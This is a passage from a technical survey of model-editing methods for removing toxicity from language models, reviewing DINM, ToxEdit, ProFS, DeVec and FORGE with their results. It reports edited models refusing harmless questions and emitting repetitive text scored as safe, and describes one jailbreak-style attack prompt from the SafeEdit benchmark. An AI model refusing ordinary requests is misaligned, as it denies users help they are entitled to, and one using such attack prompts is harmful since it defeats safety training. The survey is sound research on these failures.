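In the DINM work, "toxic" covers any harmful answer, not only abusive language. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeEdit, with nine categories of harm, including offensiveness, bias, privacy and illegal activities. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each category. The researchers combined the questions with 48 attack prompts, texts designed to make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse. One attack prompt puts the question "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?" into a scene in which a villain explains his plan, and ends with "Step 1, I will".

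Each case also has an unsafe answer, mostly from an older model that complied, and a safe answer from GPT-4 that apologises and explains the refusal. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a model refuses. A classifier built from 1,800 hand-labelled answers labels responses as safe or unsafe with about 97% accuracy.

For each of the 1,350 test cases, the experimenters edit the original model using only that case, then test the edited model on variations of the case. *Generalised defence* is the average share of safe responses across four of these variations: the same question without an attack prompt, the same question with a new attack prompt, a new question with the same attack prompt, and a new question with a new attack prompt.

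### Choosing the layer

DINM runs the safe and the unsafe answer through the model and compares their activations, $h_\ell^{\text{safe}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}$, at every layer $\ell$. The "toxic layer" is the one where they lie furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}}\rVert_2$$

In Mistral-7B, the toxic layer was the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 test cases. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was layer 29 for 1,147 cases, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21.

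This distance is weaker evidence of where toxicity is located than the causal tests behind ROME, in which restoring internal states changed the answer. Two answers with different words will have different activations whether or not one is toxic, and DINM has no control comparison, such as the distance between two safe answers. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer because each layer adds to the output of earlier ones, which biases a raw distance towards late layers.

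### Tuning one matrix on one example

DINM then freezes the whole model except for the second MLP matrix of the chosen layer, the same kind of matrix that AlphaEdit changes. It has no closed formula for the update and trains the matrix by gradient descent for ten steps. If $X$ is the harmful request, $Y_{\text{safe}}$ the safe answer and $q$ an ordinary question, the loss is

$$-c\,\log P_{W'}(Y_{\text{safe}}\mid X, S) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{W'}(\cdot\mid q, S)\,\Vert\,P_{W}(\cdot\mid q, S)\big)$$

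where $W$ stands for the original weights, $W'$ for the weights during editing, and $c = 0.1$. The first term makes the safe answer more probable. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions for the ordinary question have moved from the original ones. $S$ is a sentence that DINM adds to the end of every request, in testing as well as in training. It tells the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

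The penalty is much weaker protection than a null-space constraint. The edited and original models are identical at the first step, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero, and the penalty takes effect only after the weights have moved. It also covers only one question (in one SafeEdit case, about the pros and cons of dulling one's hearing with loud music), while AlphaEdit's projection draws on 100,000 facts.

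### Results on Llama-2 and Mistral

Generalised defence rose from 43.51% to 86.74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% on Mistral-7B. The gains were largest where the unedited models were weakest:

| Test after the edit | Llama-2 before (%) | Llama-2 after (%) | Mistral before (%) | Mistral after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, no attack prompt | 84.30 | 95.58 | 50.00 | 99.19 |
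| Same question, new attack prompt | 22.00 | 77.28 | 47.22 | 95.00 |
| New question, same attack prompt | 46.59 | 96.55 | 43.26 | 99.56 |
| New question, new attack prompt | 21.15 | 77.54 | 48.70 | 93.59 |
| Average | 43.51 | 86.74 | 47.30 | 96.84 |

The best competing editors reached 74.04% on Llama-2 and 66.12% on Mistral.

After Wang and colleagues edited Mistral with a single example from one category, it gave safe responses to more than 95% of the attacks in each of the other eight. They suggest that different kinds of harmful request trigger toxicity in the same region of the model. But a general tendency to refuse would produce the same result, and the side effects support that explanation. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologised and said they had no opinions or biases.

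Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell modestly after editing, from 55.15% to 53.37% on Llama-2 and from 51.24% to 47.53% on Mistral. The accuracy after editing was measured on one edited version of each model, the one edited with the stolen-art case, while the defence scores are averages over all 1,350 edits.

### How much the location matters

Wang and colleagues removed the parts of DINM one at a time. The scores below also include each model's success on the case used for the edit, so they differ slightly from the generalised defence scores. The first row averages the published scores of the unedited models in the same way.

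| Version | Llama-2 (%) | Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.70 | 46.10 |
| Added sentence only, no edit | 64.75 | 71.64 |
| Edit at another layer | 80.26 | 67.88 |
| Edit without the added sentence | 81.74 | 80.33 |
| Edit without the KL penalty | 89.96 | 97.40 |
| Full DINM | 88.59 | 96.55 |

Without localisation, the score fell by 28.67 points on Mistral and 8.33 on Llama-2, and Wang and colleagues conclude that locating the toxic region is very important. But the Mistral figures are identical to those they report for layer 1, so that result comes from a single poor choice of layer. Editing layer 1 did worse than using the added sentence with no edit. Edits at layers 15 and 31 scored 76.73% and 77.57%, a difference of less than a point, while moving from layer 31 to the "toxic" layer, 32, gained 19 points. That pattern doesn't suggest that toxicity builds up around a particular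 place. The last layer may be the easiest place to change the output, since only the step that turns activations into words comes after it.

Without any edit, the added sentence produced about half of the total gain, but it also lowered Mistral's TriviaQA accuracy to 40.82%. Removing the penalty made little difference. Defense improved slightly on both models, while TriviaQA accuracy rose by 1.4 points on Llama-2 and fell by 1.5 points on Mistral.

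### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Wang and colleagues also compared DINM with two standard ways of training a model to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The defence score here is the average result on two of the earlier tests, one with the harmful question alone and one with a new question and a new attack prompt.

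| Model | Method | Defence (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | unedited | 65.93 | 55.15 |
| | SFT | 81.30 | 54.63 |
| | DPO | 84.20 | 50.14 |
| | DINM | 92.20 | 51.62 |
| Mistral-7B | unedited | 47.96 | 51.24 |
| | SFT | 87.53 | 10.25 |
| | DPO | 93.70 | 6.12 |
| | DINM | 97.12 | 42.88 |

On Llama-2, DINM defended best and lost 3.5 points in question answering, compared with 0.5 for SFT and 5 for DPO. On Mistral it lost 8.4 points, while SFT and DPO lost more than 40.

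The Mistral comparison probably overstates DINM's advantage over SFT and DPO. The SFT and DPO models were trained on SafeEdit's adversarial prompts and safe answers, apparently without any ordinary questions, so little in their training reinforced answering those. A developer would normally include ordinary requests in the training data. The models' scores for summarising news articles rose slightly, which suggests that they had begun to refuse questions rather than lost their general language ability.

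DINM's results also depend on which example it uses. The DINM scores in the table are averages over three edits with different examples. But the appendix lists scores of 84.32%, 87.53% and 92.84% for the three Llama-2 edits, which average 88.23%, not the 92.20% in the table. At 88.23%, DINM still beats DPO, but by a smaller margin, and the weakest of the three edits only matches DPO.

### Whether DINM erases toxicity

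Wang and colleagues argue that DINM reduces the toxicity of the weights themselves, whereas SFT and DPO leave toxic weights in place and route activations around them. They took both the idea and the measurement from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues studied DPO in GPT-2 Medium. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell toxic web comments from harmless ones, then found the columns of the MLP blocks' second matrices that were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these columns promoted swear words and insults. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. Reactivating the toxic columns made the model toxic again.

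For DINM, Wang and colleagues trained a similar probe on Mistral. They measured the edited matrix's toxicity as the average cosine similarity between its columns and the probe's direction, and they measured how far the activations entering the matrix shifted on the 1,350 test prompts. DINM lowered the matrix's toxicity by 2.72% without shifting the activations at all, whereas SFT and DPO shifted the activations markedly and left the matrix's toxicity almost unchanged.

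The shift is zero because DINM freezes the earlier layers, the attention block and the first MLP matrix, which together determine the activations that enter the second matrix. For a given prompt, these activations stay the same regardless of how the edit affects toxicity.

The fall of 2.72% is weak evidence of erasure. It is small compared with the change in behaviour, and it was measured in the one matrix that DINM edits. SFT and DPO spread their changes over the whole network, so they should change any one matrix less. The probe was also trained on abusive web comments, while the edit trained the model to decline requests such as the one about stolen art. Making polite refusals more probable could turn some columns away from abusive words without deleting anything the model knows about selling stolen goods. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical, and they ran no recovery test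 to see whether the harmful answers return.

Later work also gives reason to question whether toxicity sits in one region. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including Mistral-7B. They treated each column and the activation that scales it as one neuron, and selected the 256 neurons in each model that best matched a toxicity probe. Setting these neurons to their post-DPO activations, with the rest of the original model unchanged, reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model (16.5% in Mistral). Most of the effect came from small shifts spread across the network.

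These results partly support Wang and colleagues' account, since DPO does leave the toxic columns nearly intact. Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities. But if so many neurons contribute to toxicity, editing one matrix probably leaves most of their contributions in place too. Subspace methods such as ProFS instead look for toxic directions and remove them from the weights of several layers.

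*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the original claim, contrasting DINM's "permanent parameter adjustments" with the possible suppression of toxicity by SFT and DPO. But the weight changes from all three methods last until someone trains the model again, so their permanence is not evidence that DINM removes toxicity.

### Pseudo-detoxification

Wang and colleagues noticed that models edited with DINM tend to produce repetitive text. In one of their examples, the edited Mistral responds to the stolen-art prompt by writing three times in a row that selling such items is against the law, and the answer counts as safe.

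Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, studied this problem in six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They use the term *pseudo-detoxification* for a drop in unsafe responses that comes from broken text, such as "Car. Car. Car.", instead of a real change in behaviour. They tested DINM on 50 SafeEdit items, using a detector for extreme repetition. Unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama-3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost only repetitive text. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

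That first test used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$ for every model, which is Wang and colleagues' setting for Llama-2 but fifty times their setting for Mistral. Dong and colleagues then tried five learning rates and between 1 and 15 steps. At lower rates, Mistral repeated itself less but gave more unsafe responses. Extra steps reduced the unsafe responses only up to a point and added repetition. A lower learning rate therefore lessens the problem but doesn't solve it. For their remaining experiments, they chose the settings that gave each model the fewest unsafe and repetitive responses combined.

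They next applied ten edits in sequence, each for a different harmful request, and tested the model on all ten requests after every edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B. Repetition increased sharply in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. In Ministral-8B the text stayed readable, but the edits interfered with one another and unsafe responses became more common. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit. Unlike AlphaEdit's loss, DINM's has no term to protect earlier edits, which may explain part of the interference. DINM can therefore fail within ten edits, and a developer who wanted to patch new attacks as they appeared would need many more. Ten requests in a single random order are too few to establish how common each kind of failure is.

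To test DINM across languages, the researchers took 60 items from SafeEdit and 40 from another safety benchmark and translated them from English into eight other languages. When they edited and tested in the same language, DINM worked consistently only on Qwen2-7B. It was much less effective on the other models, especially in Bengali and Hindi, and sometimes made them less safe.

Edits made in English also carried over poorly to other languages in most models. Qwen2-7B was again the exception, so a good result on one model is weak evidence of how well edits will carry over in another. Qwen2-7B gave unsafe responses to 86 of the 100 Chinese items before editing and to 3 after DINM edits in English. A simpler editor, which fine-tunes one layer without searching for a toxic one, reduced the number to 41.

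### ToxEdit and over-editing

DINM can cause repetition on harmful requests, and it can also damage the answers to harmless ones. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this second problem over-editing in *Adaptive Detoxification*. When they asked an edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct what to cook for a girlfriend who was ill, the model refused and apologised repeatedly.

To measure how much DINM changed ordinary responses, the original and edited models were given the same harmless instructions, and their answers were scored for similarity in meaning, with higher scores for closer answers. DINM scored 3.92 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 13.55 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 66.16 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. On Llama-3, its TriviaQA accuracy was less than two points below that of the original model, so this test of short factual answers did not reveal the almost complete change in how the model responded to ordinary instructions.

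ToxEdit keeps the original matrix and trains a copy of it to produce refusals. As the model processes a request, a linear classifier uses the last token's activation at a middle layer to predict whether the request is harmful. If the classifier labels it harmful, the model uses the edited copy for that layer. Otherwise it uses the original. ToxEdit needs no penalty on ordinary questions because they should never reach the edited weights.

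Lu and colleagues trained ToxEdit's classifier on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and placed it at the layer where it performed best. In all three models, that layer was between 10 and 15, and the classifier made almost no errors there. DINM edits much later layers, but it finds them by comparing the model's answers, whereas ToxEdit's classifier has to detect a harmful request before the model answers.

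| Model | Method | Generalised defence (%) | Similarity on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DINM | 99.40 | 3.92 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.55 | 95.36 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | DINM | 86.74 | 13.55 |
| | ToxEdit | 98.68 | 98.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DINM | 73.95 | 66.16 |
| | ToxEdit | 97.96 | 94.62 |

Nearly all the protection comes from the classifier, and the edit itself is no more selective than DINM's. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent every request through the edited copy, similarity on Llama-3 fell from 95.36 to 6.71, about as low as with DINM.

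The results therefore depend on how well the classifier handles requests unlike its training data. When the researchers trained it on 1,000 prompts from other sources, defence on SafeEdit stayed close to 100%, but similarity on harmless requests dropped to about 65. Leaving attack prompts out of the training data reduced generalised defence to 84.93%. Even with the full method, some answers were repetitive.

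ToxEdit also does not erase toxicity from the weights, because the original matrix stays in the model. Anyone who downloads the model can switch off the classifier and use that matrix for every request.

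## ProFS: removing toxic directions from the weights

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) finds the directions that set toxic text apart and deletes them from the weights, whereas AlphaEdit finds the directions that ordinary text uses and keeps the edit out of them. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) developed ProFS, originally called DeTox, in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*. It needs no gradient training and no target answer, only pairs of toxic and harmless sentences. *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021) had already applied the same idea to the vectors that represent whole sentences, subtracting a toxic component from them.

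### Deleting directions and protecting directions

Both methods multiply by a projection matrix, but on opposite sides of the weights. AlphaEdit's update $\Delta P$ filters the key before the update acts on it. ProFS filters what comes out:

$$W' = (I - P_{\text{toxic}})\,W$$

For any key $k$, the new output is the old output $m = Wk$ minus its toxic part $P_{\text{toxic}}m$. The edit removes the toxic component from every column of $W$, so no linear combination of the columns can have one.

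That is an advantage over switching off individual toxic columns like those Lee and colleagues identified. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the 500 most toxic columns from GPT-2 Medium and from a small Qwen3 model, which lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A column that promotes harmless words when its activation is positive can promote swear words when the activation is negative, so the remaining columns can still combine into toxic text.

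AlphaEdit's projection guarantees that outputs on the retain sample stay the same, up to its threshold, but not that the edit removes anything. ProFS guarantees that the edited matrices add nothing in the chosen directions, though attention blocks and unedited layers still can. It also changes how the model processes ordinary text that uses those directions.

### From sentence pairs to a projection

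The sentence pairs come from Lee and colleagues, who took harmless passages from Wikipedia and used a text-steering technique to generate a toxic counterpart for each. ProFS runs both texts through the model and records the last token's activation at each layer to be edited. With the toxic activations as the rows of $X^+$ and the harmless ones as the rows of $X^-$, the differences are

$$T_0 = X^+ - X^-$$

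Whatever the two texts have in common should cancel. In practice some ordinary language remains, so the next step removes the component that lies along the average harmless activation $\mu$:

$$T = T_0\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^{\top}}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)$$

Uppaal and colleagues call this centring. In GPT-2 Medium, $\mu$ most strongly promotes commas and words such as "and" and "the", which the model needs for almost any sentence.

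Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the main directions in $T$. The first, $v_1$, is the vector of length 1 that maximises $\sum_i (t_i\cdot v)^2$, where $t_i$ is the $i$-th row of $T$. Each later direction does the same among the vectors perpendicular to the earlier ones. The first $r$ directions give the projection matrix:

$$P_{\text{toxic}} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} v_i v_i^{\top}$$

All of them are perpendicular to $\mu$, so the edit leaves the part of an output that lies along $\mu$ exactly as it was.

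The hardest choice is how many directions to delete. In layer 14 of GPT-2 Medium, the first two directions promote swear words, but the third promotes words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", and the fourth "nation" and "globalization". These topics appear because the paired texts often differ in more than toxicity. In one pair, a passage about netball associations responding to a scandal became one about a cancelled tournament, with no abuse in it. Uppaal and colleagues deleted two directions in GPT-2 Medium and ten in each larger model. Some of those ten may well be harmless. In a later explainer under the same title, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) warn that deleting too few directions leaves toxicity behind and deleting too many can remove useful abilities.

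### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have two entries. A harmless sentence produces $(1, 0)$, which is also the average $\mu$, and its toxic counterpart produces $(1.6, 0.8)$. The difference is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $\mu$.

If the edit removes this raw direction, an ordinary output of $(1, 0)$ becomes

$$(1,0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

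The vector is now a fifth shorter and points 37 degrees away from its original direction, so later layers receive a distorted signal on nontoxic text.

If we centre first, we delete the part of the difference that lies along $\mu$, which leaves $(0, 0.8)$. The direction to remove is then $(0, 1)$, and removing it does not change the ordinary output.

| Output before the edit | After removing the raw direction | After removing the centred direction |
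|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) | (1, 0) |
| Toxic (1.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) | (1.6, 0) |
| Harmless slang (1, 0.3) | (0.50, −0.37) | (1, 0) |

Centring leaves some of the toxic signal in place. The raw projection makes the toxic and ordinary outputs identical, but after the centred projection they still differ in the first entry. Centring also doesn't fully protect harmless slang, which loses the part it shares with the toxic direction, as the last row shows. This happens because centring protects only the average of ordinary text, whereas AlphaEdit uses its retain sample to protect a whole space of directions.

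An experiment on GPT-2 Medium shows the same trade-off. With centring, toxicity fell from 48.00% to 26.83% and perplexity rose from 29.70 to 32.50. Without centring, toxicity fell to 9.91%, but perplexity reached 94.89 and the model wrote nonsense, which probably explains part of the low toxicity score.

### Results and the comparison with DPO

Uppaal and colleagues tested five models on the difficult portion of RealToxicityPrompts and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. ProFS used 500 pairs and DPO used 2,000.

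| Model | Toxicity (%): unedited | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: unedited | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.00 | 36.36 | 26.83 | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 | 36.42 | 30.40 | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 | 23.96 | 26.03 | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 | 45.31 | 43.49 | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 | 43.67 | 37.36 | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 |

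ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO on every model except Mistral-SFT, a version of Mistral already fine-tuned on example answers. Its reductions ranged from 44% in GPT-2 Medium to 6% in OPT. On every model except OPT, perplexity rose by 7–10%, more than with DPO. The perplexity test is also favourable to ProFS, because the test text comes from the same collection as the harmless sentences that define $\mu$.

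The larger models' average scores on seven reasoning and reading tasks changed little. Mistral 7B's average fell by about one point when calculated from its individual task scores, though the published average implies a smaller drop. Its largest drop was three points, on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. DPO might do better with more tuning, since Uppaal and colleagues reused default settings from earlier work on GPT-2 and trained the larger models only with LoRA.

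The researchers also tried ProFS on a broader set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. A judge model chose the edited Mistral's answers over the original's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. These win rates are weak evidence of safety. In one example, where a user asked how to steal colleagues' banking passwords with a fake website, the judge chose the edited model's answer, "You can't, but you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed", over the original model's answer that it can't be done.

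In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 papers on methods that need no gradient training. ProFS is the only method they list that edits weights, and they record no test of it against adversarial prompts or for excessive refusal. In their own experiments with eight methods, those that intervene inside the model often lowered its general usefulness.

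### Few examples and wrong labels

ProFS needs little data. On GPT-2 Medium, it reduced toxicity to 30.64% with 50 pairs, while DPO left it at 47.38% with the same 50 pairs and at 37.61% with 1,000. With five pairs, ProFS reduced toxicity to 40.68%, but results varied by several points between random samples. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds on one GPU, compared with 187 seconds for DPO.

Uppaal and colleagues explain the difference by describing ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. In a simplified model with one linear layer, DPO's first gradient also depends on toxic and harmless activations, but it averages over examples, so the noise cancels only when there are many of them. ProFS uses SVD to separate the strongest common directions from the noise directly. In GPT-2 Medium, DPO's first gradient overlapped with the ProFS subspace more than a random matrix would, especially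 in later layers. This supports the comparison for the first step, but full DPO training takes many steps. Yang and colleagues found that the final effect of DPO was spread across the network. They also shifted activations along a toxicity direction, without changing any weights, and this reduced toxicity more than DPO did.

Wrong labels barely affect ProFS. When the researchers swapped the labels in half the pairs, toxicity was 28.15% after ProFS, compared with 51.40% after DPO, which was worse than the unedited model. Swapping a pair turns its row $t_i$ into $-t_i$, which leaves $(t_i\cdot v)^2$ unchanged, so SVD finds the same directions. Only $\mu$ can shift slightly, because the average now includes some toxic sentences.

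This also means that ProFS barely uses the labels. It deletes whatever differs most between the two sides, so swapping every label would give nearly the same edit. The test therefore shows that ProFS is robust to swapped labels, but it doesn't show what happens when the pairs are badly chosen. If most of the toxic sentences were also in a particular dialect, ProFS could delete features of the dialect along with the insults.

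### Which layers to edit

DINM picks one layer by the distance between two answers, while ProFS edits every layer from roughly the middle of the network upwards. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the choice mattered a great deal:

| Layers edited | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| 1–10 | 74.63 | 38.41 |
| 5–15 | 44.81 | 30.06 |
| 10–20 | 32.04 | 30.37 |
| 15–24 | 26.83 | 32.50 |
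| 1–24 | 49.80 | 46.25 |

Editing the lowest ten layers made the model much more toxic. The directions that ProFS finds there evidently do something other than carry toxicity.

Duan and colleagues found the same problem at both ends of the network. They applied ProFS to Qwen3 with 500 pairs and looked at the top direction in each layer. In layers 21 and 22 this direction promoted swear words, but in the last layer it promoted words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting". ProFS normally edits the last layer, so it would delete a harmless direction there.

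Duan and colleagues' method, GLOSS, collects candidate directions from all layers and keeps those whose most strongly promoted words often appear on a list of bad words. It combines these into one subspace and projects it out of every MLP block. They report lower toxicity than with ProFS on six models. But a word list favours directions for swearing over directions for politely worded insults.

### Splitting a toxic task vector

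ProFS represents ordinary language by a single average. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) use other fine-tuned models instead. They start from a task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning on toxic text makes a model more toxic, subtracting that task vector from the original weights should make it less toxic. But fine-tuning also changes weights the model uses for ordinary writing, so the subtraction damages those too.

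Their method, DeVec, first separates the toxic update $A_{\text{tox}}$ from what it shares with other updates to the same model, such as ones trained on physics problems, clinical notes and general instructions. For each update $A_i$, SVD gives a projection matrix $P_i$ onto the space that its columns span. The method multiplies these matrices together and examines the eigenvalues of the product. With two updates, each eigenvalue is the squared cosine of an angle between the two spaces: 1 for a direction they share and 0 for one that belongs to only one of them. DeVec counts a direction as shared above 0.85, which for two updates means an angle below about 23 degrees. It then subtracts only the rest:

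$$W' = W - \lambda\,(A_{\text{tox}} - P_{\text{shared}}A_{\text{tox}})$$

This separation can fail if the updates are full-rank. The columns of each update then span the whole space, so every direction counts as shared and none is left to subtract.

On Llama-2-7B, the results on two toxicity tests and four tests of general ability were:

| Method | ToxiGen toxicity (%) | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity (%) | Average ability score |
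|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Subtract the whole task vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
| DeVec | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2–34.7 |

DeVec has two ability scores because the researchers built a separate toxic vector for each toxicity test. The "47%" reduction in the abstract is a drop of 47 percentage points on ToxiGen, or 59% of the original score. Splitting the vector clearly helped, since subtracting the whole vector reduced toxicity less and lowered ability more. DeVec's advantage over Model Surgery, which edits selected weights using a linear probe, is less clear, because Model Surgery kept MMLU at 41.7 while DeVec lowered it by about two points.

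The pool of other models acts much like a retain set. Ability declined fastest when the pool contained only two chat models and declined more slowly as Damirchi and colleagues added others.

### Projecting at run time

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, leave the weights alone and change the last layer's activation, $h$, each time the model is about to choose a token:

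$$h' = h - \beta P h$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength. To find $P$, they let the model continue 2,000 prompts and scored each continuation with a toxicity classifier. They masked each token in turn and marked it as toxic if masking it lowered the score by at least 0.5. For each marked token, they computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to $h$, which gives a direction in which a small change to $h$ makes that token more likely. The top 1,024 directions from an SVD of these gradients form the toxic subspace.

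If $e_j$ is the output layer's vector for token $j$ and $p_j$ the token's probability, the gradient for a toxic token $y$ is

$$e_y - \sum_j p_j e_j$$

The subspace therefore consists largely of the output vectors of toxic words, measured relative to the average prediction. Removing it should reduce toxic words more than abuse phrased in ordinary words.

Singh and colleagues compared the method with the released DeTox models. The unedited models had higher toxicity scores in their tests than in the ProFS experiments, so the figures from those tests can be compared only with one another.

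| Model | Toxicity (%): unedited | DeTox | Run-time projection | Perplexity: unedited | DeTox | Run-time projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.39 | 34.78 | 31.39 | 7.71 | 8.94 | 9.19 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29 | 28.73 | 25.94 | 8.96 | 10.52 | 12.18 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.89 | 42.33 | 36.21 | 13.35 | 16.01 | 15.31 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.25 | 24.49 | 53.93 | 30.01 | 33.46 | 30.16 |

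On the three larger models, the run-time projection beat DeTox by about three to six points, and average accuracy on seven tasks barely changed. But perplexity rose by 15–36%, which contradicts the paper's closing claim of lower toxicity "without increasing perplexity". The projection increased Mistral's time per token by about 3%.

Singh and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-2 Medium to the limited capacity of small models. A simpler explanation is that the method uses 1,024 perpendicular directions and GPT-2 Medium's activations have only 1,024 entries, so the "toxic" subspace is the entire space. At the chosen strength of 0.1, the method then shrinks every activation by 10%. Activations in Mistral and GPT-J have 4,096 entries, so the subspace still covers a quarter of the dimensions, whereas ProFS uses ten directions per layer.

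Anyone who runs the model from its original weights can leave this projection out, but a developer could build it into the weights. Multiplying the output matrix by $I - \beta P$ has the same effect as applying the projection to $h$ just before that matrix. Building it in would not work for a variant that applies the projection only when a classifier predicts a toxic next token. On Mistral-7B, that variant did better than the constant projection on both measures, with toxicity at 28.60% and perplexity at 8.58.

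## FORGE: projected edits against toxic and biased text

Like AlphaEdit, *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the output for particular keys, whereas ProFS deletes whole directions from the weights. The system finds the word that makes a text toxic, picks a harmless replacement, and changes the weights so that the model is more likely to produce the harmless word than the toxic one. One of its two editors uses AlphaEdit's projection to keep the change from affecting ordinary text.

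### What should replace an insult?

AlphaEdit requires a target output for each edited key. When the edit corrects a fact, the new answer determines the target. An insult has no single correct replacement, because many harmless words could follow the same opening. DINM used refusals as its targets, which may be why its edited models also refused harmless questions.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) tests AlphaEdit as a way to make a model refuse harmful prompts. The researchers took the keys to edit from harmful prompts, the desired outputs from refusals, and the keys to preserve from ordinary instructions. They then edited one MLP layer about a third of the way up Llama-2-7B-Chat. Safety improved by only 0.4%, and they concluded that null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behaviour.

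FORGE's results suggest that this conclusion is too broad. FORGE uses the same kind of constraint, but it gives the editor a specific target word at a specific point in the text, and it edits several layers. Either difference could explain the better results. The difference in task could also explain them, since avoiding an insult isn't the same as refusing a request.

### One sentence through the pipeline

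Suppose a model receives the prompt "My neighbour is left-handed." and continues "He is a rotten cook." The scores in this example are made up, but the thresholds and other settings are from FORGE.

The model first writes its continuation by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A toxicity classifier called Detoxify then scores the text from 0 to 1 after each token. "He is a rotten" scores 0.08 and "He is a rotten cook" scores 0.35. The threshold is 0.1, so toxicity begins at "cook".

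The word that pushes the score over the threshold may not be the offensive one. FORGE therefore removes each of the last five tokens in turn and scores the text again. If $\phi$ is the classifier's score, $y$ the text up to the onset and $y^{(-i)}$ the same text without token $i$, FORGE repairs the token with the largest value of

$$\Delta_i = \phi(y) - \phi(y^{(-i)})$$

Removing "cook" lowers the score by 0.27, to 0.08. Removing "rotten" leaves "He is a cook" and lowers the score by 0.34, to 0.01, so FORGE repairs "rotten".

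To find a replacement, FORGE takes the 30 tokens that the model rated highest at that position. It puts each one in place of "rotten", scores the result, and counts the token as toxic if the score is above 0.1. Four of the 30 might look like this, where the logit is the number the model gives each token before converting these numbers to probabilities:

| Candidate | Logit | Toxicity of "He is a ... cook" | Sorted as |
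|---|---|---|---|
| rotten | 6.0 | 0.35 | toxic |
| lousy | 5.8 | 0.22 | toxic |
| good | 5.5 | 0.01 | acceptable |
| careful | 5.1 | 0.01 | acceptable |

The target is the acceptable token with the highest logit, here "good". The edit has to make the model prefer "good" to the highest-rated toxic candidates, "rotten" and "lousy". For FORGE, the toxic candidates are the equivalent of an old fact and "good" is the equivalent of a new one. But the sorting step checks only toxicity, not meaning, so the edited model praises the neighbour's cooking instead of insulting it.

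After the edit, the model regenerates the whole continuation. FORGE keeps the edit if the toxicity of the full text has risen by no more than 0.02. "He is a good cook" passes. If the model instead produced "He is a good cook for an idiot", the score would rise and FORGE would restore the old weights, add "rotten" to a list of tokens to suppress, and try again with new candidates. This check rejects edits that only move the insult later in the sentence.

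FORGE then scans the rest of the text for the next toxic word. It stops when no prefix crosses the threshold, when it has made 15 repairs, when the total size of the edits for one text is too large, or when the editor repeatedly fails to find a solution.

### Two editors and their guarantees

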